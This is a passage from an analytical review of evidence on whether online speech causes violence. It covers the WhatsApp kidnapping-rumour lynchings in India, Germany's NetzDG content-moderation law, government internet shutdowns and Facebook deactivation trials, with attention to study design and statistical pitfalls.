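Journals prefer clear findings, and researchers often abandon projects when they find no effect. Suppose online speech raises violence by 5 percent, and 100 teams each estimate the effect with a standard error of 10 percentage points. An estimate has to exceed 19.6 percent to count as a statistically significant increase. About seven teams will exceed that by chance, and their estimates will average 24 percent. If only those seven publish, readers will see seven consistent studies whose average estimate is nearly five times the true effect.

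A team that finds no average effect can also look for one in part of its data. It can divide places by hate groups, past votes, segregation, income or education. Even if none of these factors changes the effect, five independent tests have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. An effect in hostile places is easy to publish because it fits the idea that social media amplifies existing hatred. But an effect in less hostile places would also fit a theory. Müller and Schwarz note that, in standard models of rational persuasion, people with weaker prior views should change their minds more.

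Selective reporting is a particular concern for studies that use instrumental variables. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020), in *Methods Matter*, examined more than 21,000 statistical tests from leading economics journals and found the strongest signs of selective reporting in these studies. Researchers usually check for missing results by comparing many estimates of the same effect to see whether the least precise ones are also the largest. There are too few studies of online speech and violence to do this, and they measure exposure in different units.

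The filter is incomplete, since the studies of Iraq and East Germany were published and Bursztyn and colleagues report their null average effect, though in an appendix table. Researchers can also limit their own freedom to choose analyses by registering their plans. For the Russian survey, the team stated in a registry entry, *Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, 2018), that it would study attitudes and stigma and expected stronger effects among men. Registration is less convincing for research on existing police records, because researchers cannot prove that they wrote the plan before looking at the data.

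## Did WhatsApp rumours cause the lynchings in India?

In 2017 and 2018, mobs in India killed about thirty people they had mistaken for child kidnappers. Warnings about kidnappers were circulating on WhatsApp, and the deaths became known as the "WhatsApp lynchings". The studies of Germany, Russia and the United States compare places with more and fewer users of a platform. Nobody has managed to make that comparison for the Indian killings, so the evidence that WhatsApp rumours caused them comes mainly from what police, suspects and reporters said afterwards.

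### The killings and the counts

The series seems to have begun in the eastern state of Jharkhand, according to NDTV's *An unverified child abduction case may have set off mob killings*. In May 2017, mobs murdered seven people in two places near the town of Jamshedpur. A year later the rumours had reached much of the country. In June 2018, villagers in Assam killed two men from Guwahati who had stopped to ask for directions. On 1 July a crowd killed five men in Rainpada, a hamlet in Maharashtra. Two weeks later hundreds of people stoned an IT worker to death in the southern village of Murki.

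Some of the warnings used footage from other countries. In one clip, a man on a motorcycle snatches a child from the street. The BBC's *Social media rumours in India* (2018) traced it to a safety film by a child welfare group in Pakistan. Somebody had cut the ending, where the man brings the child back and holds up a sign about how quickly a kidnapping can happen. The BBC estimates that mobs killed ten people after the clip spread, but it does not show how many of the attackers had watched it.

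India's national crime bureau kept no separate figures on such lynchings, so journalists counted the dead from news reports. The most detailed count, by the data-journalism organisation IndiaSpend, appeared in Business Standard's *Child-lifting rumours caused 69 mob attacks, 33 deaths in last 18 months* (2018). Sen (2018), in *Mob Lynchings in India*, and BuzzFeed News' *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp* give other totals. IndiaSpend's later figures appear in Scroll.in's *In Bihar, five people have been killed in just one month* and Gaon Connection's *Child-lifters don’t exist, say the police. So, why these mob lynchings?*

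| Source | Period | What it counts | Attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Standard | January 2017 to early July 2018 | Attacks over kidnapping rumours | 69 | 33 |
| BBC | February 2014 to July 2018 | Fatal attacks linked to social media rumours | 23 | 31 |
| Sen | Year to July 2018 | Deaths after social media rumours | not given | 28 |
| BuzzFeed News | From May 2018 | Killings that officials linked to WhatsApp | 16 | 29 |
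| Scroll.in | 2012 to August 2019 | Attacks over kidnapping rumours | 87 | 44 |
| Gaon Connection | 2017 to 2019 | Attacks over kidnapping rumours | 106 | 35 |

The totals differ partly because the sources use different definitions. IndiaSpend's own figures are also inconsistent. It gives a total of 33 deaths, but its counts of 11 for 2017 and 24 for 2018 add up to 35, and the last row of the table has more attacks than the row above it but fewer deaths.

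All these databases probably miss many attacks, because IndiaSpend and the BBC searched only English-language news. IndiaSpend's database had nine attacks in all of Bihar from 2012 to August 2019, but the police chief of Patna, the state capital, counted at least 12 in her city in about two weeks.

In both counts, most of the attacks happened within a few months. IndiaSpend recorded 69 attacks in 2018, 94 percent of them between May and July, and the BBC counted 23 fatal attacks, 20 of them between April and July 2018.

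### What happened at Rainpada

The best-documented case is the Rainpada lynching, which BuzzFeed News reconstructed from interviews, video and a hospital report. For months before the attack, videos about kidnappers had circulated in the area. One showed a photograph of dozens of dead children while a man's voice warned in Hindi of outsiders who stole children for their organs. The photograph was from Syria, taken after a chemical attack. Young people who had left to work or study in the cities forwarded these videos to their villages' WhatsApp groups, and people who saw them told their neighbours. Some parents stopped sending their children to school.

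On the morning of 1 July 2018, five men from a nomadic tribe got off a bus a quarter of a mile from Rainpada, on their way to its weekly market. According to the police and defence lawyers, one of them offered a nine-year-old girl cookies. A 22-year-old student raised the alarm and began to question the men, and others joined in. Soon about 40 people were beating them while a few hundred watched and cheered.

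The nearest police were 10 miles away. A member of the village council and a few others got the five men into the council office and locked the door, but the crowd broke in and killed them all. Dozens of people filmed the attack on their phones. The police used the footage to identify suspects and arrested 28 people.

Both the warning videos and footage of the killing exist, but the link between them is inferred from what the suspects told the police. They said they had attacked the men after watching the videos. They had a reason to say so, because a man who feared for his children looks less guilty than one who killed strangers for no reason. The district's police superintendent added that 26 of the 28 suspects were WhatsApp users in their early twenties, but that doesn't distinguish them from the many young WhatsApp users nearby who attacked nobody.

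It is still plausible that the five men would have reached the market without the rumour. Members of the crowd shouted about kidnappers as they broke into the office, and people do not normally kill a stranger for offering a child a cookie.

It is harder to tell whether the killings would have happened without WhatsApp, and more detail about that morning cannot settle it. The councillor who tried to save the men owned an old Nokia phone and could not read, yet he had been hearing about kidnappers for months from neighbours and their children. The story might have reached Rainpada anyway through phone calls and market gossip, in which case the rumour caused the deaths but WhatsApp added little. But WhatsApp may have made the difference if the story would otherwise have died out in another district or arrived without pictures of dead children.

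### Why nobody has repeated the German study

Researchers cannot tell how many kidnapping videos reached a district, or in which week, because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipients can read them. Müller and Schwarz, by contrast, could count the posts on a public Facebook page and look up where its users lived. Researchers also lack figures on how many people in each town use WhatsApp. Matzat (2024) notes in *Rural Internet and Religious Identities* that even the mobile-coverage data economists use for other developing countries are unavailable for India.

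News reports named WhatsApp as the source of the rumour in only 19 of the 69 attacks listed by IndiaSpend, though they blamed false stories on social media of some kind in 77 percent. BuzzFeed News counted only killings that officials had blamed on WhatsApp. Such a list cannot show that WhatsApp raised the number of lynchings, because it leaves out lynchings that did not involve WhatsApp and villages that received the videos but had no attack. In Mullangi, six miles from Rainpada, residents were so frightened by the rumours that they stopped going out to their fields, but BuzzFeed News mentions no attack there.

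### The closest natural experiments

Matzat's draft paper is the closest to a natural experiment in rural India. The government connected about 100,000 village councils to fast broadband by 2017 and left another 150,000 for later, starting mainly with the areas that needed the least new cable. Matzat compares places within 10 kilometres of the boundary between the two groups. Schools just inside the connected area were 20 percentage points more likely to have internet access than those just outside, so the rollout did change exposure to the internet.

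Places with early broadband had about 0.5 percent more assaults between 2018 and 2022 across India, and 12.8 percent more in Jharkhand. The study adds one to each count before taking logarithms, as several studies in other countries do. Where assaults were otherwise close to zero, these percentages therefore amount to roughly one extra assault per 200 village councils over the five years nationally, and about one per eight in Jharkhand.

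The data on assaults come from news reports, and journalists may hear about an assault more easily if it happens in a connected village. Matzat replies that mobs and riots involving supporters of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) became more common, while those involving supporters of its main rival did not. Better reporting is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation. But the estimates concern the effect of broadband on assaults of every kind, so they cannot show how WhatsApp affected the number of lynchings.

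Schutte, Karell and Barrett, in *Online speech and communal conflict*, studied Koo, a now-defunct Indian network similar to Twitter and popular with Hindu nationalists. They compared hashtags with 99 attacks on Muslims and Christians in ten states between September 2020 and February 2022. Attacks were more frequent on the day after "Jai Shri Ram" ("Glory to Lord Ram") took up a larger share of activity on Koo. The phrase is an expression of devotion that some attackers also use as a battle cry. Hashtags about Kabir, a saint whom many Indians associate with harmony between religions, were followed by fewer attacks. Hashtags about cricket, used as a placebo, did not predict attacks.

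The link between hashtags and attacks disappeared when internet outages affected more districts. This resembles the German result and has a similar weakness. The data cover ten states over 531 days, or 5,310 state-days, but include only 99 attacks, so few attacks can have coincided with an outage. The hashtag counts cover the whole Hindi-language network, so, like the German count of posts, they track only a shared mood. Schutte and colleagues accept that this type of study cannot prove cause. "Jai Shri Ram" is also not a false rumour, so even a proven effect would be weak evidence about kidnapping videos.

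### What WhatsApp users told interviewers

The best-known research on the lynchings themselves is *WhatsApp Vigilantes* (Banaji, Bhat and colleagues, 2019), a report from the London School of Economics. It draws on 65 in-depth interviews and 16 focus groups with about 275 WhatsApp users in four large states, interviews with ten experts, and more than 1,000 messages that participants chose to share. Local organisations and other trusted contacts helped recruit participants, who ranged from city professionals to villagers who could not read.

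"WhatsApp Vigilantes" concluded that people mostly spread the false messages behind mob violence out of prejudice and ideology, not because they were ignorant or new to the internet. It describes the typical sender of hateful messages as a Hindu man of upper or middle caste who is comfortable with technology. Users with less technical skill, especially women and members of oppressed groups, were less likely to forward them. If that is right, teaching people to spot a doctored video will do little, since many senders either believe the message because it suits them or don't care whether it is true.

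Banaji and colleagues make an exception to this finding for the kidnapping rumours, though it is often applied to all the lynchings. They found no clear pattern in the caste or religion of attackers and victims in those cases. People forwarded the warnings because they distrusted strangers and trusted whoever had sent the message. Some thought it a civic duty, and others wanted to be first with local news. Prejudice explains attacks on Muslims over cows better than it explains the attack at Rainpada.

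WhatsApp paid for the research through one of 20 awards it made in 2018, and the conclusion that people have overestimated the role of technology suits the company. But the researchers also made points that the company probably did not want to hear. They wrote that WhatsApp must take responsibility for the deaths, and they asked it to restrict forwarding to one group at a time.

The interviews are good evidence about why people trust and forward a message. A participant can explain that he passed on a warning because it came from his uncle, but he cannot know whether a lynching two districts away would have happened if he had deleted it. The interviews were also with ordinary users, whereas Straus surveyed Rwandans who had confessed to taking part in the killing. To show that prejudice matters more than digital illiteracy, researchers would have to measure both in many places and compare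 them with the number of attacks in each.

### Would a correction have helped?

In an experiment reported in *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism*, Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui (2024) tested whether people approve less of mob violence when they learn that the rumour behind it was false. In late 2022 their teams visited 1,800 Hindus in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh and 1,500 people in the Pakistani province of Punjab. Each person listened on headphones to three short news bulletins about mob attacks modelled on real ones. In India, the rumours accused Muslims of abducting a Hindu woman to convert her, transporting cow meat, and deliberately spreading COVID-19. In Pakistan, the rumours were about insults to Islam.

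Some bulletins, chosen at random, included a correction in which the newsreader said that reporters from several television channels had investigated for a month and found the rumour baseless. Afterwards people rated their support for the attackers on a ten-point scale and estimated their neighbours' support.

The correction lowered support for the attack by 8 to 10 percent in India and by 17 to 19 percent in Pakistan. A 10 percent fall from an average of 5 points, for example, would bring support to 4.5. Unexpectedly, people who distrusted the other religious group responded about as much as everyone else. The correction also made more people want the mob punished. In the bulletin about cow meat, however, it made Indians less likely to believe the rumour but no less supportive of the attack, apparently because they had other reasons to approve of it.

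This randomised experiment is strong evidence that a correction changes what people say they support, but much weaker evidence about whether rumours cause lynchings. Everyone in the experiment heard the rumour, so the researchers could not measure how much support there would have been without it. Badrinathan and colleagues acknowledge that the rumour may only be a pretext for violence. None of the bulletins involved a child kidnapper. Facebook funded this study too, and the researchers measured opinions within minutes of the correction, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

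For ethical reasons, the experiment did not include a question about whether people would join a mob. In Rainpada, a hamlet of about a thousand people, a few hundred cheered the beating and about 40 took part, so most of those who approved on the spot did not strike a blow. Their approval may still have mattered, because the few who tried to protect the victims had to face the whole crowd. Lower support for mob violence might therefore save lives by giving rescuers more allies, even if it never changed an attacker's mind. However, reporters took a month to produce the correction used in the experiment, and the men at Rainpada were dead within hours of arriving by bus.

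### Older habits of mob violence

India had lynchings long before it had smartphones. BuzzFeed News cites reports of more than 2,000 between 2000 and 2012, but it doesn't name the reports, so the figure can't be checked. Older media could also inflame violence. In 1987, state television broadcast a serial based on the Hindu epic *Ramayana*. *Ancient Epics in the Television Age* (Yang, Saia and colleagues, 2026) found that violence between Hindus and Muslims increased in the short run in places with a stronger television signal.

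These precedents show that lynchings can happen without WhatsApp, though WhatsApp may still have made them more common. Kidnapping rumours in particular had rarely led to killings before 2017. IndiaSpend searched the English-language press back to 2010 and found only one earlier case, in Patna in 2012.

Another explanation is that attackers had learned they could get away with lynching. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, put more weight on the normalisation of vigilante violence than on the internet. Scroll.in's *Mob attacks on rumoured child lifters are back with a vengeance* (2019) reports that vigilantes killed 44 people over cows between 2015 and 2018, often with support from police or politicians. In July 2018 a government minister garlanded eight men convicted of lynching a meat trader. In a survey of Indian police, one in three thought it natural for a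 mob to punish people for killing a cow.

Impunity explains the kidnapping cases less well. By early July 2018 the police had arrested at least 181 people in connection with 21 of the attacks. Only about 30 percent of the attacks happened in BJP-governed states, and a regional party governed Odisha, which had the most. A general tolerance of mobs may explain why frightened people beat strangers instead of calling the police, but it does not explain why they did so mostly between May and July 2018.

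A real rise in kidnapping does not explain the lynchings either. Recorded kidnappings and abductions of children rose by 41 percent between 2014 and 2016, but most of the states with the highest numbers were not those with the most lynchings. Jharkhand, which had the most lynching deaths, ranked nineteenth for kidnappings. No one found evidence in any of IndiaSpend's 69 cases that the victims had tried to take a child.

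Changes in news coverage may explain part of the increase. IndiaSpend counted 8 attacks and 11 deaths in 2017, and 61 attacks and 24 deaths in the first half of 2018. Attacks rose nearly eightfold while deaths roughly doubled, as we would expect if newspapers had begun to report beatings they used to ignore. But newspapers are unlikely to have missed many killings of this kind, and the BBC's list of fatal attacks also rises steeply in 2018. Local media may also have contributed to the violence, since NDTV found that the kidnapping rumours appeared there as well as on WhatsApp. An attack by people who first heard the rumour from a newspaper would then be wrongly attributed to WhatsApp.

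WhatsApp's growth cannot by itself explain when the attacks happened. The service had about 200 million users in India in early 2018 and more than 400 million by 2019, yet the attacks nearly stopped in the second half of 2018. The rumour, however, did change from month to month. The evidence is consistent with the view that a frightening rumour sets off the violence and WhatsApp helps spread the rumour, but it doesn't show how far the rumour would have spread without WhatsApp.

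### Did the forwarding limits work?

In July 2018, WhatsApp began to label forwarded messages in India, removed a quick-forward button, and limited forwarding to five people or groups at once. It also bought newspaper advertisements about false rumours. IndiaSpend recorded nine attacks in the first six days of that month. It counted 61 attacks that year by 6 July and 69 for the whole year, which leaves only about eight in the remaining six months.

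WhatsApp's changes coincided with several other measures. On 5 July the home ministry ordered every state to act, police forces began to monitor social media and broadcast denials, and Tripura cut off mobile internet for 48 hours. The rumour may also have been fading on its own. The attacks had subsided after the Jharkhand killings of May 2017 without any limit on forwarding.

The fall was also too quick for the limits to be the main cause, because the limits could work only on phones with a recent version of the app. When BuzzFeed News checked the phones of a dozen young people around Rainpada, one had the latest version. Many villagers copied apps from one another instead of downloading them. Banaji and colleagues found that younger users often installed unofficial versions of WhatsApp that still allowed mass forwarding.

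Even on an updated phone, a user could forward a message to five groups of up to 256 members each. One forward could therefore reach 1,275 other people, more than the population of Rainpada, though most groups were far smaller. WhatsApp estimates that the changes reduced bulk messaging by 25 percent worldwide, but nobody knows whether forwarding of kidnapping videos fell by as much.

In the summer of 2019 the attacks returned while the limits were still in force. Rajasthan had 20 in three days, Uttar Pradesh had nearly 20, and mobs in Bihar killed five people in August. The limits were not enough to prevent another wave. They may have made it smaller, but there was no comparable part of India without the limits to test this against.

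### A study that could settle the matter

Existing records could answer part of the question. In 2016 Reliance Jio launched a mobile network with free calls and data, which forced its rivals to cut their prices. To study school test scores, Khaitan and Khetan compare districts that had high 4G coverage at the launch with districts that had low coverage. Researchers could make the same comparison for lynchings.

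They would need police records of all mob attacks from 2014 to 2019, in every language and whatever the motive, and the people classifying the attacks should not know how good the local coverage was. Fact-checkers' archives could show when the kidnapping story first appeared in each regional language. The regression would then resemble the German one:

mob attacks = β × (4G coverage × rumour circulating in the local language) + district effect + month effect + error

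If cheap mobile internet made the rumour deadlier, β would be positive. Attacks on suspected thieves could serve as a placebo. If they also rose in districts with good mobile coverage whenever the kidnapping rumour was circulating, the cause of both increases would probably be better reporting or general unrest.

This would measure the effect of mobile internet as a whole, which also brings YouTube, news sites and a quicker way to call the police. Isolating WhatsApp's effect would require the company's help. Encryption hides the contents of messages, but WhatsApp can evidently count them, since it publishes estimates of bulk forwarding. It could release the number of videos forwarded in each district each day without revealing their contents.

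Better still, WhatsApp could introduce its next restriction on forwarding in randomly chosen districts first. Suppose it had done so in half of India's districts at the start of May 2018. About 65 attacks took place over the next three months, so about 32 would have been expected in each half without the restriction. If the restriction had prevented half of the attacks, researchers would have had roughly a 60 percent chance of detecting the effect. If it had prevented a fifth, the chance would have been little more than 10 percent. Copycat attacks and videos that crossed district borders would have lowered both chances. A convincing trial would therefore have to run through several waves of rumours and count non-fatal attacks as carefully as deaths.

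## Does removing posts or cutting access reduce violence?

Mob attacks on supposed kidnappers returned to India while WhatsApp's forwarding limits were still in force, but that doesn't show that the rumours were harmless. A measure against speech can fail to reduce violence even if the speech causes it, because most of the posts may circulate with or without the measure. Estimating the effect of the posts requires a comparison with a world without them, while estimating the effect of a law or shutdown requires a comparison with a world without that measure.

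Suppose posts cause 20 of the 30 attacks per 100 exposed towns, and a new law makes the network delete half of those posts. Attacks might fall by 10 per 100 towns, or not at all if the network deletes posts after everyone has read them, or if the few people willing to attack someone move to a service that ignores the law. According to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Germany fined the messaging service Telegram €5.125 million in 2022, partly because it had no channel for reporting illegal content.

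A measure can also reduce violence by making attacks harder to organize. If the network deletes posts that name a time and a meeting place, attacks may fall even if nobody hates migrants any less. The law would have worked, but this would not show that hateful posts persuade people to attack.

### What the German law required

The best-known test of deletion is Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, which took effect in October 2017. It required social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany to provide a button for reporting illegal posts, remove hateful content within 24 hours of a report, and publish figures twice a year. From January 2018 they risked fines of up to €50 million. *Germany's NetzDG* (Counter Extremism Project, 2019) explains that these fines were for systemic failure to delete illegal content. Companies typically checked a reported post against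 their own rules first. If it broke none, they checked it against the German criminal code and blocked illegal posts only in Germany. Twitter received nearly 500,000 reports in 2018 and removed at least 50,000 tweets.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, first checked whether the law changed what people could read. They collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee". Google's Perspective software gave each tweet a toxicity score, which predicts the share of readers who would find it rude or disrespectful. "I don't like refugees" scores 0.41 and "Refugees are trash" scores 0.8. After the law took effect, the scores of the most toxic quarter of users fell by 19 percent compared with other users' scores. Among people who followed the far-right AfD's account, scores fell by 5 percent.

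The 19 percent figure is probably too high. It comes from the users whose tweets were most toxic before the law, and some of them must have been unusually angry at the time and would have calmed down anyway. This effect, called regression to the mean, would appear as a drop just as the law began. The 5 percent figure is more reliable because it does not depend on selecting users by their earlier tweets.

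Both figures come from an archive that holds only the tweets Twitter had not removed, so the average would fall even if people wrote as much abuse as before and others read it for a day before it disappeared. Visits to the four largest platforms the law covered rose by about 9 percent relative to sites it did not cover and to other countries, so users did not leave in large numbers. But total traffic is weak evidence of where the few potential attackers went.

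### Attacks before and after the law

To measure the effect on violence, Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared municipalities with more and fewer people who had been active on the AfD's Facebook page, the same measure of exposure that Müller and Schwarz had used in their first study. If deleting posts prevents attacks, attacks should have fallen more where more people had been seeing the posts. The data cover 4,466 municipalities from 2016 to 2019 and 10,080 incidents, more than three-quarters of them property damage. The regression is:

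asinh(attacks) = θ × (local AfD page users per resident × after the law) + controls × after the law + municipality effect + quarter effect + error

The researchers' preferred estimate of θ is −0.009 (standard error 0.002), which they interpret as a 1 percent fall in attacks for each additional standard deviation of AfD page users.

That percentage is accurate only if asinh, the inverse hyperbolic sine, behaves like a logarithm. Asinh can handle zeros, which a logarithm can't, but the two are similar only when counts are large, and at least 86 percent of the quarterly counts here were zero. When a municipality goes from one attack to none, the asinh of its count falls by 0.88, so a fall of 0.009 amounts to roughly one fewer attack per 100 municipalities each quarter. The average was about 14 per 100, so the fall would be about 7 percent rather than 1 percent.

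The smaller figure fits the other evidence better. The researchers report that in their earlier German study, one standard deviation more AfD page users was associated with a 10 percent higher chance of an attack in a given week. A law that made AfD followers' tweets 5 percent less toxic might plausibly have removed a tenth of that association, but it is less likely to have removed most of it.

A general decline in attacks could also produce a negative θ. Suppose a town with many AfD page users has 4 attacks a year and a town with few has 2. If attacks halve everywhere for unrelated reasons, the first town has 2 fewer and the second has 1 fewer, and the regression may count the difference as an effect of the law. Jiménez Durán and colleagues present good evidence against this explanation. Attacks had already fallen a long way from their early 2016 peak before the law took effect, yet the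 gap between more and less exposed municipalities stayed about the same until then. Attacks also did not fall faster where the AfD had won more votes. If anything, they fell more slowly there, so a general decline in attacks in far-right areas does not explain the result.

The federal election of September 2017 is a bigger problem, because it took place a week before the law began to apply. The regression controls for how each municipality voted. But if AfD supporters posted less about refugees after the campaign, the effect would have been largest in towns where many people used the party's page, and vote shares would not capture that. The toxicity of tweets also began to fall in the last quarter of 2017, before any platform could be fined. Platforms may have prepared early, or part of the fall may have had another cause.

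Even if the estimate is right, it does not show how many attacks the law prevented nationwide. The quarter effects remove any change that all municipalities shared, including a drop in attacks that the law may have caused everywhere.

### Did the law change minds or disrupt plans?

The researchers looked for a change in attitudes in a large German household survey that questioned the same people in 2016 and 2018. Regular social media users did not become friendlier to refugees than people who rarely or never used social media, and the same was true among AfD supporters. If the law reduced attacks, it probably did so without making many people less hostile.

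Jiménez Durán and colleagues suggest that it made attacks harder to coordinate. They report that the estimated effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one. This evidence is weak. They could determine the number of attackers in only 9 percent of incidents, and the two coefficients are −0.002 and −0.001, so rounding could account for much of the ratio. Group attacks were also more common in their data and nearly all the counts were zero, so the same percentage fall in both kinds of attack would produce a larger coefficient for group attacks.

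The researchers also compared Germany with other countries, using a method called synthetic control. They combined 21 countries into an artificial Germany, weighted so that its rate of hate crime before 2017 matched the real Germany's. Lithuania received 55 percent of the weight, and Poland, Italy and Austria about 10 percent each. From 2018 to 2020, the real Germany had about 250 fewer violent hate crimes a year than the artificial one. The count includes hate crimes against every group, not just refugees.

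To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the exercise 21 times, each time pretending that a different country had passed the law. Germany had the most extreme result of the 22 countries, which gives a p-value of 1/22, or 0.045, the lowest this test could produce. The result holds when Lithuania is excluded, and homicides did not show a similar fall. But it concerns one law in one country, and the last of the three years was the first year of the pandemic, when countries restricted movement to different degrees.

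The law may also have restricted free expression, which these comparisons do not measure. Germany fell from third place in 2016 to seventeenth in 2020 in an index of freedom of expression based on expert opinion. Jiménez Durán and colleagues do not know whether the law was responsible, and they warn against treating their findings as blanket support for content moderation. Müller and Schwarz (2025) are more confident in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, writing that the law had instant effects online and offline and disrupted the channels that turn hatred into violence. They also propose that platforms use language models to soften hateful posts instead of deleting them, which might distort public debate less. But the NetzDG evidence is about deletion. If deletion worked by disrupting plans, softening a post while leaving in the meeting place would not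 help.

### Governments that switch off the internet

An internet shutdown blocks every post, along with maps, news and calls for help. India has carried out about half of the world's known shutdowns, according to *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019), a study of their effect on protest. HuffPost India (2019) cites a count of 349 between 2012 and 2019. Human Rights Watch reports that the authorities say they need shutdowns to stop rumours on social media from causing violence.

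Rydzak tested this claim by comparing shutdowns with records of collective action, which ranges from peaceful marches to riots. His main result, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, was that shutdowns were more strongly associated with an increase in violent collective action than in nonviolent action. That is the opposite of what the authorities promise. One possible reason is that a shutdown might prevent a peaceful march, which needs a route, a time and organisers who can keep order, but not a riot, which needs little planning.

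But the same pattern would appear if officials cut access mainly when they expected a riot. For example, a state might disconnect only its troubled districts, which would each have had 8 riots with the internet on, and prevent 3 riots in each. The calm districts stay online and have 1 riot each. A researcher would find 5 riots in every disconnected district and 1 in every other, and might conclude that shutdowns cause riots. District fixed effects would not solve the problem if the unrest is new. Comparing each district with its own previous week would not solve it either, because officials act when they expect unrest to grow.

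Governments often order internet shutdowns because unrest has begun or is expected, so the number of riots during a shutdown is weak evidence of the shutdown's effect. Human Rights Watch's *India*, a statement on shutdowns in the three years to the end of 2022, lists 127 outside Jammu and Kashmir. State governments ordered 54 of them because of actual or expected protests and 18 in response to communal violence.

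Another 37 of the shutdowns were meant to stop cheating in school exams or exams for government jobs. They would make a much better natural experiment, since exam dates have nothing to do with whether a riot is likely. A researcher could compare exam days with and without a shutdown, which would control for the extra police and for the young people busy sitting the exam. But as with the German internet outages, very few attacks would coincide with 37 short shutdowns.

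### Killings during Syrian blackouts

Gohdes (2015), in *Pulling the plug*, compared daily records of people killed by government forces in the Syrian civil war with the dates of internet blackouts. Killings were significantly higher during blackouts, especially in areas where government troops were fighting armed opponents. According to a CPH Tech Policy Brief on her later book, Syria had seven nationwide shutdowns between 2011 and 2014.

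Witnesses cannot easily upload evidence without the internet, so the records might miss more deaths during a blackout. Gohdes estimated the number of undocumented deaths with and without internet access and found no systematic difference. This makes the increase in recorded killings more credible and counts against the idea that the government used blackouts to hide massacres.

Her explanation, in Good Authority, is that the government cut access as part of its offensives. Rebels used their phones to coordinate and even to aim weapons, so an army preparing to attack had a reason to disconnect them first. Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone* notes that fighting had already increased the day before the blackouts. The blackouts cannot have caused that earlier increase, so at least part of the association comes from the decision to attack.

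Her findings therefore show that blackouts accompany state killing, but not how many people the army would have killed in the same offensives with the internet on. It might have killed fewer, because the rebels could have defended themselves better and residents could have warned one another.

In later work, Gohdes examined where internet access was available as well as when it failed. *In dozens of countries, governments rely on Internet shutdowns to hide repression* (Dyer, Banerji and Gohdes, 2020) describes the data, which cover more than 65,000 killings by government forces between 2013 and 2015, broken down by Syria's 14 governorates. The government tended to kill selected targets where people were online and it could spy on them, and killed more indiscriminately where it restricted access. Restoring access might therefore change which people the government kills as well as how many.

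Concealment of violence may matter more elsewhere. Iran cut access to the global internet in November 2019 while its security forces were shooting protesters, and reconnected the country only after the protests had stopped. Amnesty International spent six months identifying 304 of the dead, far more than reports had documented just after the protests. A researcher who used those early reports to compare violence before and during the shutdown would have greatly underestimated the violence during it.

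### Why a shutdown differs from an accidental outage

The findings from India and Syria don't contradict the German study, in which attacks on refugees fell during internet and Facebook outages, because the research in the three countries didn't measure the same thing. Nobody in Germany timed an outage because they expected violence, so timing, the main problem in the Indian and Syrian research, is a much smaller problem there.

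The people committing the violence also differed. The German attackers were private individuals, and losing the internet might have deprived them of an audience or an accomplice. In Syria, the army carried out the attacks, and it cut off its opponents while keeping its own means of communication. Indian protesters often see a shutdown as an act by the government they are protesting against, so it can add to their anger in a way that an outage caused by a faulty cable in Germany does not.

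Most of the German outages were also brief, while people in a long shutdown have time to organise by telephone or in person, if they still can. The German estimate could therefore be correct even though violence was higher during Indian shutdowns, and a government still might not reduce violence by switching off the internet for weeks.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Researchers can avoid the timing problem by deciding at random who goes offline. In a deactivation trial, they pay some users to close their accounts temporarily and compare them with users who keep using theirs. An early month-long trial in the United States reduced political polarisation but did not clearly change how much people disliked supporters of the other party.

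Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) used the same method in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, a study in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats fought a war in the 1990s. They recruited people through Facebook advertisements and selected 556 who followed at least one news or political page and hardly ever used Twitter or Reddit. The treatment group was asked to stay off Facebook from 7 to 14 July 2019, a week that includes the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, when arguments about the war are most intense.

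Before the trial, the researchers registered a prediction that people who left Facebook would think better of other ethnic groups. Instead, those who deactivated their accounts reported lower regard for other groups than those who stayed. They also knew less about current events and seemed somewhat happier. These results match the American findings and suggest that the treatment worked as intended.

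The researchers then looked for an explanation and found that the effect came mainly from people in ethnically uniform areas. Someone in an almost entirely Serb town may encounter Bosniaks only on Facebook. Leaving the platform removes hostile posts but also a Bosniak former classmate's holiday photographs, and the hostile talk in the local café continues. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and with about 260 people in each group, a difference between subgroups could easily be due to chance.

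A second trial only partly supported the explanation. *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) used the same design in Cyprus, which is divided between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Leaving Facebook had no detectable effect on attitudes towards the other group. The effect again depended on how mixed people's offline networks were, but only among the 2021 participants. The Bosnian result is therefore a reason to doubt that leaving Facebook reliably makes people more tolerant, but it isn't good evidence that Facebook reduces ethnic hostility in general.

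These trials measure what people say about other groups, not whether they attack anyone, and one can change without the other. If the NetzDG study is right, the German law reduced attacks without improving attitudes, so a trial that measured only attitudes would have missed its benefit. We can learn little about the rare person who might throw a petrol bomb from a small fall in the average Bosnian's regard for other groups. That person may also not be among those who answer an advertisement and agree to give up Facebook for a week.

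The trials also take only individual participants off the platform. A participant who deactivates her account stops seeing posts, but her neighbours still see them and can still use the platform to gather a crowd. A law or a shutdown affects everyone at once. If violence depends mostly on people finding accomplices, a trial could correctly find that leaving Facebook doesn't change an individual's attitudes, even though a measure covering the whole town would prevent attacks.

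## Does seeing hateful posts make individuals violent?

Apart from the trials that paid people to leave Facebook, most of the research so far compares towns, counties or weeks. It can show that attacks rose in a place without showing what happened to anyone who lived there. A post can lead to an attack in at least four ways. It can persuade a reader that a group is dangerous or less than human. It can leave his opinions unchanged but convince him that others would approve of an attack, or that nobody would punish it. It can help people who already want to attack someone to find one another and agree on a time. Or it can tell them where a target lives. These routes lead to different predictions:

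| Route | Who attacks | When |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | People who were not hostile before | Gradually, after long exposure |
| Approval or impunity | Hostile people who had held back | Soon after a popular post or an unpunished attack |
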